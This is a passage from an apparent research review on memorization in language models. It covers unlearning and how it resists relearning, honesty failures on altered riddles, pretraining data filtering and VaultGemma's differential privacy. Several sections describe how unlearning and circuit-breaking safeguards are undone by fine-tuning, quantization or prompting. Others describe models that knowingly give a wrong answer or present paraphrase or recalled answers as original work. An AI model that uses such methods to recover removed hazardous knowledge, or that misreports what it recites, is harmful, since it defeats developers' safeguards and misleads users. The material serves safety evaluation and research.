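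Much of the knowledge was still in the model despite the low rating. When Hu and colleagues zeroed out the layer that RMU had corrupted and then retrained the model, the rating for written answers reached 4.84. The damaged layer had kept the model from using that knowledge in writing.

The objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. It does not apply to quantization, which adds no training data. It does little to weaken the evidence from the recovery of *Order of the Phoenix*, because clues in a question cannot supply a novelist's sentences. The TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues also withstands the objection, since it required the model to write book titles and included a control that scored zero. Feng and colleagues themselves recommend memorization tests as a strict standard. Under that standard, unlearning has failed if a test shows that the model still has a passage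 memorized, but a negative result does not show whether unlearning succeeded.

Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice results are more open to the objection that retraining teaches a model to guess from clues in the answer options. For example, wrong options for a historical date might cluster around the right one, and retraining could teach a model to choose the middle year. They ruled out such clues for the invented birthdays by showing that a model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2% after retraining. They did not rule out clues for the real dates, but results from a newer unlearning method suggest that any such effect is small.

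### A method that resists relearning

Xiao and colleagues studied why relearning works so quickly. They recorded the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those states varied most. A few of these directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

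Their theory explains the pattern. If a component has variance σ² and relearning lasts *T* steps, the recovered share of the change is approximately:

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here *c* is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change in a dominant component, it will have reversed only about 2% of the change in a component with one hundredth of the variance. Dominant components reflect what many examples have in common, so almost any related training data affects them. The derivation relies on a linear approximation of how the model learns.

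Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the model's internal states before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning had to act on the minor ones. They combined this with two earlier techniques: MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of the layers thought to store facts, and CIR, which filters shared directions out of each weight update. They evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on unrelated ones.

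| Method, on WMDP cybersecurity questions | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | n/a | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components only | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

CIR produced most of the improvement, and targeting minor components added to it. The final model resisted relearning without losing much general knowledge. On the historical dates, the same combination scored 30.9% after relearning, which is close to guessing. If retraining on dates taught models to exploit clues in the options, this model should have scored higher. Clues alone are therefore unlikely to explain why models unlearned with other methods recovered so much.

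It is an open question whether this would work for memorized text. Exact wording is specific to one passage, so minor components might be the right place to intervene. Merullo and colleagues offer some indirect support. They found that deleting parts of the weights that matter little on average damaged recitation far more than reasoning. But Xiao and colleagues tested only facts, and they left quantization and adversarial prompts to future work.

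### Broken models that look resistant

Resistance to relearning is meaningful only if the model still works. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether the model loses other abilities too. Developers want irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact, but the study found only one apparent case. After many successive unlearning requests, some models failed at everything. Relearning restored some of these almost completely, while others never recovered.

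Relearning restored the collapsed models, but quantization and adversarial prompts did not. An evaluator who used only those two tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The relearning results are weaker evidence about what unlearning left behind. In the experiments with a single unlearning request, Xu and colleagues retrained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the entire forget set. Accuracy returned to about 77% for some methods, compared with 78.9% originally, but this training could have taught the model the material again.

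Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined what unlearning changes inside a model. For each weight, they measured how strongly a small change would affect the model's predictions on a set of texts. They compared this sensitivity before and after unlearning for the forget set, for closely related material that the model should keep, and for general text. They applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP and sorted the results into four classes:

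- **No-op:** almost nothing changed.
- **Partially localized:** sensitivity changed more for the forget set than for related material.
- **Collateral dominant:** it changed at least as much for related material as for the forget set.
- **Globally destructive:** general text was affected about as much as the targeted subject.

They then tried to bring the hazardous knowledge back by relearning, on 11 of the 12 models.

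| Class | Methods | Accuracy regained through relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Partially localized or collateral dominant | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Globally destructive | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

A low recovery figure in the last column is evidence of removal only if accuracy on the forget set first fell and the model's other abilities survived. The best model from Xiao and colleagues meets both conditions. Gradient ascent regained far less than RMU, which regained 27.4 points, but it had reduced the model to guessing on the forget set and damaged its general language ability so badly that relearning had little to build on. The no-op methods regained almost nothing because the model had never lost the knowledge.

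The class depends on the model and the material as well as the method. On WMDP, NPO changed the model's sensitivity by 6.1% for the hazardous material and 12.2% for related subjects. Using NPO to unlearn the *Harry Potter* novels changed the same model's sensitivity by 13.3% for the novels and only 0.03% for related material. Unlearning a particular set of books may therefore be easier to confine than unlearning a field of knowledge. These figures measure where the model changed, not whether it still holds the text, and Ataee and Triantafillou ran their relearning test only on the hazardous knowledge.

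## Honesty training and memorized answers

Refusal training and unlearning are meant to keep certain material out of a model's replies, while honesty training is meant to make the replies truthful. Memorized material can interfere with honesty training. A model may repeat a falsehood it learned from the web, give the memorized answer to a familiar question after someone has changed the question, or misdescribe the text it is reciting.

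A model lies only if it has the right information and states something else. A false answer can also come from inattention, when the model could answer correctly but overlooks a detail in the question, or from inability, when it would get the answer wrong however the question was worded. Honesty training directly addresses only lying and overconfidence.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracies. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" counts. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

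Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model only repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

The pretraining objective explains why this could happen. Suppose 70% of the web pages that discuss a question repeat a myth and 30% correct it. A perfect predictor of web text would give the myth a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used, would produce it every time. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because the training data makes them probable. A small model may not have learned the myth well enough to repeat it.

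The choice of questions could also explain why larger models did worse, since Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But they added 380 questions without this filter, and larger models also did worse in model families that they had not used for filtering. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax, so the form of the questions was probably not the cause.

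The mirror superstition appears on the web in many wordings, and a model can restate it freely. Most imitative falsehoods are therefore closer to abstracted knowledge that happens to be false than to memorized text. The answers were also not clearly lies, because the models had learned to predict what people write and had little or no training to say what is true.

Soon after TruthfulQA's release, models with additional training, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better on it but still scored well below humans. A high score from a current model would be harder to interpret because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, and the model may have memorized the corrections along with the myths.

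AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark with 6,000 expert-level questions, measures a different part of honesty, which is how readily a model admits ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so post-trained models evidently still differ greatly in this respect. But these questions test gaps in knowledge, where the model has no popular falsehood to recall.

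### Famous phrases with a different ending

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of them, Memo Trap, tests models on memorized text in the strict sense. Each of its 936 prompts asks for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. A prompt of this type might ask for a sentence ending in "breakfast" and then supply "To be, or not to be, that is the". The test compares the probability the model assigns to the requested ending with the probability it assigns to the famous one.

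McKenzie and colleagues explain the failure as a conflict between information in the weights and information in the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on the weights. The same conflict appears in tasks without famous text. In another winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes, and GPT-4 changed the misspelled word "prios" to "priors". A third task redefines familiar symbols, such as by setting π to 462. Strong expectations of any kind can therefore override an instruction, and a memorized quotation is an extreme case.

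*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks declined with model size but recovered in still larger models. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on every task either stayed flat or fell and then recovered as models grew. Since a single example helped this much, many of the failures were probably not due to a lack of ability.

### Simple problems with one condition changed

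RoR-Bench extends the idea from phrases to whole solutions. To build it, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Recitation over Reasoning*) collected brain teasers and children's reasoning problems in Chinese, then changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

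The researchers tested models on 158 pairs of text problems, five times each. They also repeated the test with an added instruction that the problems contained no errors and that the model should follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
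| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without it | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 52 points across all the models. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made little difference.

The instruction tested whether the gap arose because models sensibly took the altered condition for a typing error and answered the question the user probably meant. The average gap was still 47 points with the instruction. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4% and made some models so literal that they questioned the meaning of "fair" in a problem about a fair game.

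Part of the gap exists because the researchers chose original problems that leading models already answered well. Of the altered problems, 32 have no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than 10% of such cases. These problems come closest to testing honesty, since the right reply is to tell the user that the question cannot be answered. A model that always offers a solution might fail them even if it had never seen the original.

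To distinguish memorization from inability, researchers need a version of the altered problem that no longer resembles the famous one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed well-known puzzles slightly so that the answers became obvious. They then had models rewrite 64 of these easy versions in a new setting with the same logic, and people checked the rewrites.

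| Model | Famous puzzle | Made easy | Made easy and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better when the easy puzzle no longer resembled the famous one. Rewording the puzzle recovered 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o had lost, but only 9 of the 27 that o1 had lost. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the resemblance rather than from an inability to follow the logic.

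### Two fathers, two sons and a fourth fish

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes an altered riddle that shows how a memorized answer can compete with the question. In the original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, and one father says that this is enough for everyone to have one. Two fathers and two sons sound like four people, so three fish seem too few. The solution is that there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson, with the man in the middle being both a father and a son.

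In the altered version they catch four fish, so four people can have one each and there is nothing to explain. Only one of the riddle's 40 words differs between the versions. A model that has memorized the riddle may still answer "grandfather, father and son". This doesn't strictly contradict the text, because three people could have a fish each and leave one over. But it explains a puzzle that is no longer in the question, and the researchers marked it wrong.

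As a made-up example, suppose the 39 shared words make the family answer 20 times as probable as the literal one, while the number 4 favors the literal answer by a factor of 5. The odds are then 4 to 1 for the family answer, so the model would give it 80% of the time. If the model had seen the riddle more often and the shared words favored the family answer by 100 to 1, the number 4 would only reduce the odds to 20 to 1.

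Suppose the model first writes that four fish, at one each, are enough for four people. It then predicts the answer from text that includes that sentence. If the sentence raises the odds of the literal answer by a factor of 50, they go from 4 to 1 against to about 12 to 1 in favor. Reasoning could help in this way without changing what the model has memorized.

Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models on 30 such pairs, ten times per riddle. They also gave each model the first 40% of every original and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows five of the models.

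| Model | Originals recited nearly verbatim | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while a group of 100 people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what we would expect from the competition between answers.

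Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones, so a model can memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. The study does not establish why Gemini did better, though post-training is one possibility.

In the recitation test, GPT-5.4 declined to continue four of the 30 riddles, then complied with all four when the researchers asked again.

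### Newer models and extended reasoning

According to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The low scores therefore apply to early 2026 models when they answer almost immediately.

Scores with reasoning turned on are much higher. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), one person's homemade test, tested two Claude Opus models (4.7 and 4.8) and two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) on 94 short prompts, some of them altered riddles. Each run got 92 or 93 right. GPT-5.4 scored 93 at a very high reasoning setting, although it had solved fewer than half of the altered riddles in the other study. The two studies used different questions, so this comparison can only suggest that reasoning helps.

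Results on other trick questions seem similar. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a category of questions that invite a default assumption. The average score was 51.7%, but Claude Opus with extended reasoning reached 87%. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test with more than 200 questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench everyday reasoning human baseline* lists two newer models just above that baseline, Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Neither benchmark consists of altered versions of well-known questions, so a model could do well without overcoming a memorized answer.

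Reasoning may not make models fully reliable, even on simple problems. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than other models, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of a problem that had the same structure and difficulty.

The early-2025 reasoning models did badly on RoR-Bench, so reasoning is not enough unless it includes a check of the changed detail. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested models on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the familiar answer is 9 and the correct one is 12. The models could do the arithmetic but often didn't apply the unusual condition. By default they mostly worked straight through without checking, and making them start in a way that led them to reconsider their steps raised performance by up to 60%. The same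 intervention made them worse at simple factual questions, so constant rechecking is not a complete solution.

Honesty training that rewards admissions of uncertainty might not help much with altered riddles, because a model that recalls a familiar solution may not be uncertain. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) reports a link between memorization and overconfidence in models' assessments of their own knowledge. A follow-up question could help distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie. If the model gives the family answer and then says that the group caught three fish, it has misread the riddle. If the model notes the fourth fish in its reasoning, recognizes that the family answer no longer fits and gives it anyway, there is reason to suspect dishonesty.

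### Whether a model can tell that it is reciting

A model might report accurately on its own memory even when it misuses what it has memorized. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and nothing more, then compared the lists with the original entries. All the models tested could judge how much to list once they were large enough.

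This is encouraging, but it does not show that a model can distinguish wording it recites from wording it composes. A model could produce a list of the right length by recalling entries until none remained, without any separate knowledge of how many it had stored. It could also answer "have you memorized this?" correctly by guessing, as anyone could for a famous speech, so a useful test needs passages whose fame does not reveal whether the model can recite them.

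If a model quotes a passage with a few words changed and calls the quotation exact, the claim is false even if most of the wording is right. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new prose. They measured only copying, not whether the model presented that prose as the novel's. An honest model that could not reproduce the text would say so.

Training against copying could make this problem worse. ParaPO, for example, left a base model almost unable to quote on request. If such a model produces a paraphrase when asked for a poem, the paraphrase protects the copyright holder but misleads the reader unless it is labeled as one. Evaluators would need to score both how closely the output matches the source and whether it is correctly labeled as a quotation or a paraphrase.

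### Recalled answers with reasoning attached

A model can also attach reasoning to an answer or method it has recalled. In one puzzle that Malek and colleagues made easy, an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether all of them can end up the same color. They can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both become maroon.

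The famous version starts with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, and the answer is no. The usual proof adds the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and takes the remainder after division by 3, which no meeting can change. The remainder is 1 at the start but would be 0 if all 45 chameleons were the same color, so they can never all become the same color.

OpenAI o1 applied this argument to the easy version. The starting remainder is 0, the same as when all 47 are maroon, so o1 answered that this outcome was possible. The answer is right, but the proof is incomplete. A matching remainder means only that the argument doesn't rule the outcome out, and o1 never described the meetings that would produce it. In 22 of its 97 solutions to the easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with reasoning almost identical to the original solution.

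Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, studied written reasoning in more detail. They altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants and classified each step in a sample of solutions written by five small open models. Only about half of the steps were logically sound. One type of error was a premise that distorted the puzzle's clues, such as "three fish" when the riddle has four. These results are approximate because the automatic classifier agreed with people 71% of the time.

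A model can reason badly without misreporting how it reached its answer. It can also give a valid explanation for a riddle whose answer it has memorized, but the explanation becomes misleading if the model claims to have worked out an answer it only recalled. The puzzle studies graded answers and reasoning and did not test such claims.

An evaluator may mistake a recalled benchmark answer for a solved problem, even if the model hasn't lied. Developers can remove some leaked answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After Anthropic updated a blacklist and reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But blocking web pages can't prevent a model from recalling an answer stored in its weights. Altering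 the questions is a better check for recall, because the memorized answer is then wrong.

### A direct comparison

None of these studies gave a model honesty training and compared its effects on memorized text and on abstracted knowledge. Researchers could make that comparison with invented material, as in the biography experiments. They would pretrain a model on true and false statements about an invented world, putting half of each in a single fixed passage and half in many different wordings. For every falsehood, the model would also see a correction from a source that the rest of the data shows to be reliable, so that it had the information it needed to answer honestly.

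The researchers would then train the model for honesty on unrelated subjects and test it on the invented world. They would check whether it repeats the falsehoods, whether it answers correctly when a familiar question has changed, and whether it can identify the passages it can recite. Unseen passages in the same style would show how well it could do by guessing. The researchers would run every test before and after honesty training, with and without extended reasoning.

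Researchers would also need to confirm that the model could retrieve the corrections equally well for falsehoods learned in many wordings and for those learned from a fixed passage. Otherwise, a model that could recite a correction but not use it would look dishonest. If honesty training then corrected only the falsehoods learned in many wordings, the failure would be specific to memorized text. If it corrected neither kind, the training itself would be too narrow.

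## Two models trained not to hold the text

Refusal training, output filters and unlearning all deal with text that a model has already learned. Developers can also try to stop the model from learning it, so that there is no memorized text for safety training to suppress. One way is to remove documents from the pretraining data, as the *Deep Ignorance* project did with hazardous biology. Another is to limit how much any single passage can change the weights, as Google did when it trained VaultGemma.

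### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to build open-weight models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a safer stand-in, they targeted the material covered by the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark that many unlearning studies use. Their filter had two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, which produced a list of 6,178. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.
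2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and decided which to remove.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword stage caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore compared two versions of the filter. The "strong filter" removed everything the keywords flagged. The "weak filter" used the keywords alone for most of pretraining and added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Even running both stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

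Both models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The table shows their results on three tests. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, without seeing the options | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
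| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

A model can score 46% on the original benchmark by always choosing the longest answer. For the first column, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored close to chance on the second test but not on multiple choice. They may have learned a little from documents the filter missed, or the options may still have contained clues.

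These tests measure knowledge of facts, not recitation. Filtering should work at least as well on memorized text if the filter catches every copy, because a model can piece together a fact from several sources but can rarely produce the exact wording of a page it has never seen. This filter selected documents by subject, however, so it would have missed a hazardous paragraph quoted in an article with only one listed term.

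### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject. This is harsher than most relearning tests because the data covers the missing material directly. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training safeguards could withstand.

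The comparison included two such safeguards. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights that leave the model's internal states unchanged on harmless text and redirect them on hazardous text. The second adds latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the internal states to bring out the hazardous knowledge and train the model to withhold it anyway.

Before any fine-tuning, these methods performed about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model could not see the options. They also outperformed filtering when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had much less to recover.

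Filtering does not prevent every unwanted behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering should work well for memorized text, because exact wording is a very precise kind of knowledge.

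### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and can miss short hazardous passages in the documents that are kept. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

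The filtered models were easier to retrain than *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much as models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, while those trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. *DETER* (2026) reports an even smaller margin for a model with about a billion parameters, where 0.10 million tokens of medical text were enough to undo filtering, compared with 2.09 million when the researchers also trained the model against medical text during pretraining.

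These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. A model could learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it learned enough facts to pass a test. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless it says how resistance was measured.

Filtering also affects later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused medical and ordinary questions at nearly the same rate. The researchers suggest that a model can recognize a filtered subject because the subject is unfamiliar. However, the filtered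 models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It keeps hazardous sentences in the training data, puts a marker before each one and teaches the model to refuse. It reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more of the hazardous subject. The two findings are compatible, because recognizing a whole unfamiliar field is easier than separating dangerous questions from harmless ones within it. But a model trained on marked text still learns that text, so its developers rely on suppressing it.

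There is little evidence from the largest language models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. But Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes it as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the company probably removed the data from later training and did not repeat pretraining without it.

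Filtering is more established in models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Cost may explain the lack of large experiments on language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and that results take a long time.

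### Limiting what one passage can teach

A filter needs a description of what to remove, which nobody has for private information. Differential privacy needs no such description, because it limits the influence of every passage. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **M** is the training algorithm. It includes random steps, so the same data can produce different models.
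- **D and D′** are any two datasets that differ by one protected unit, such as a single passage.
- **S** is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would recite that passage.
- **ε (epsilon)** limits how much more likely the passage can make a result. A smaller value gives stronger protection.
- **δ (delta)** is a small extra allowance, which developers set very close to zero.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every set of results. It still holds after any processing that does not use the original data, so unusual prompts, rounding the weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text and methods not yet invented cannot make it fail. A relearning test, by contrast, can show only that particular attempts failed.

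Developers usually meet this condition by changing how the model learns from each batch of text. For every sequence in the batch, the algorithm computes a gradient *g*, which is the change to the weights that would most improve the model's prediction of that sequence. It then takes three steps:

1. **Clip.** If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to that length by replacing *g* with *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).
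2. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random amount in every direction, with standard deviation σ*C*.
3. **Update.** Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

Suppose *C* is 1 and σ is 0.6. One sequence can move the total by at most 1, while the noise in the same direction is typically about 0.6, so the noise can largely obscure the sequence's effect. If 10,000 sequences push the weights the same way because they follow the same grammatical rule, their combined effect can reach 10,000, and the noise hardly matters. The model can therefore learn what many sequences have in common but very little that is unique to one. Choosing each batch at random adds protection because it hides which updates a sequence contributed to.

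### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google released VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B, with σ at about 0.61 and an average of 518,000 sequences per batch. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

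Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence to the training data can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, ignoring δ. If a model trained without a certain sequence had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a passage from it, training on the sequence could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, or 7.5 in a billion including δ.

Google also ran the standard memorization test on about a million passages from the training data. It found no exact or approximate copies, defining approximate copies as those differing by up to 10%. All the other Gemma models had detectable rates of memorization.

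The cost was a large loss of ability.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, put the model's usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. But the steep drop on trivia is expected, because clipping and noise mainly hide information that occurs in few sequences, including many facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate than Gemma 3 1B when writing about AI, with average factual scores of 43.2% and 51.9% respectively.

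### Why repeated text is poorly protected

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a passage occurs in *k* sequences, the limit rises from e² to e²ᵏ. The table applies this limit to the passage with a one-in-a-billion chance, again ignoring δ.

| Copies in the training data | Largest possible increase | Highest chance the guarantee permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a billion |
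| 3 | 403 times | 4 in 10 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million times | 49% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion times | no useful limit |

These are upper bounds, not predictions. Still, copies would be common in the training data even if the web had no duplicates, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. *VaultGemma* states that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

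In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, and so were more likely to be repeated in its training data. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, its rate rose to 9.8%. Google's test had missed this memorization because it sampled passages at random, and most of those probably occurred only once.

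Some of these completions may be good guesses. Diwan and colleagues did not test a model that had never seen the passages, and in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 could complete some of another model's training sequences. But VaultGemma also produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long string of characters that looks random and is practically impossible to guess, so it had evidently memorized some repeated text. This does not violate the guarantee, which was very weak for passages with so many copies.

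Repetition matters for facts too. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Its training would therefore give good protection to a private letter posted once, but not to a famous page of a novel quoted on hundreds of websites.

Removing duplicates before training would make the guarantee more useful. Some developers already do this for ordinary models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal information, as well as duplicate and near-duplicate sequences to reduce memorization.

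### When measurements and proofs disagree

A model can be safer in practice than its guarantee requires. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers repeated up to 50 times. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone, and clipping with noise. The table shows how many times the addresses and numbers had to be repeated before the researchers could recover at least half of them.

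| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | not reached |
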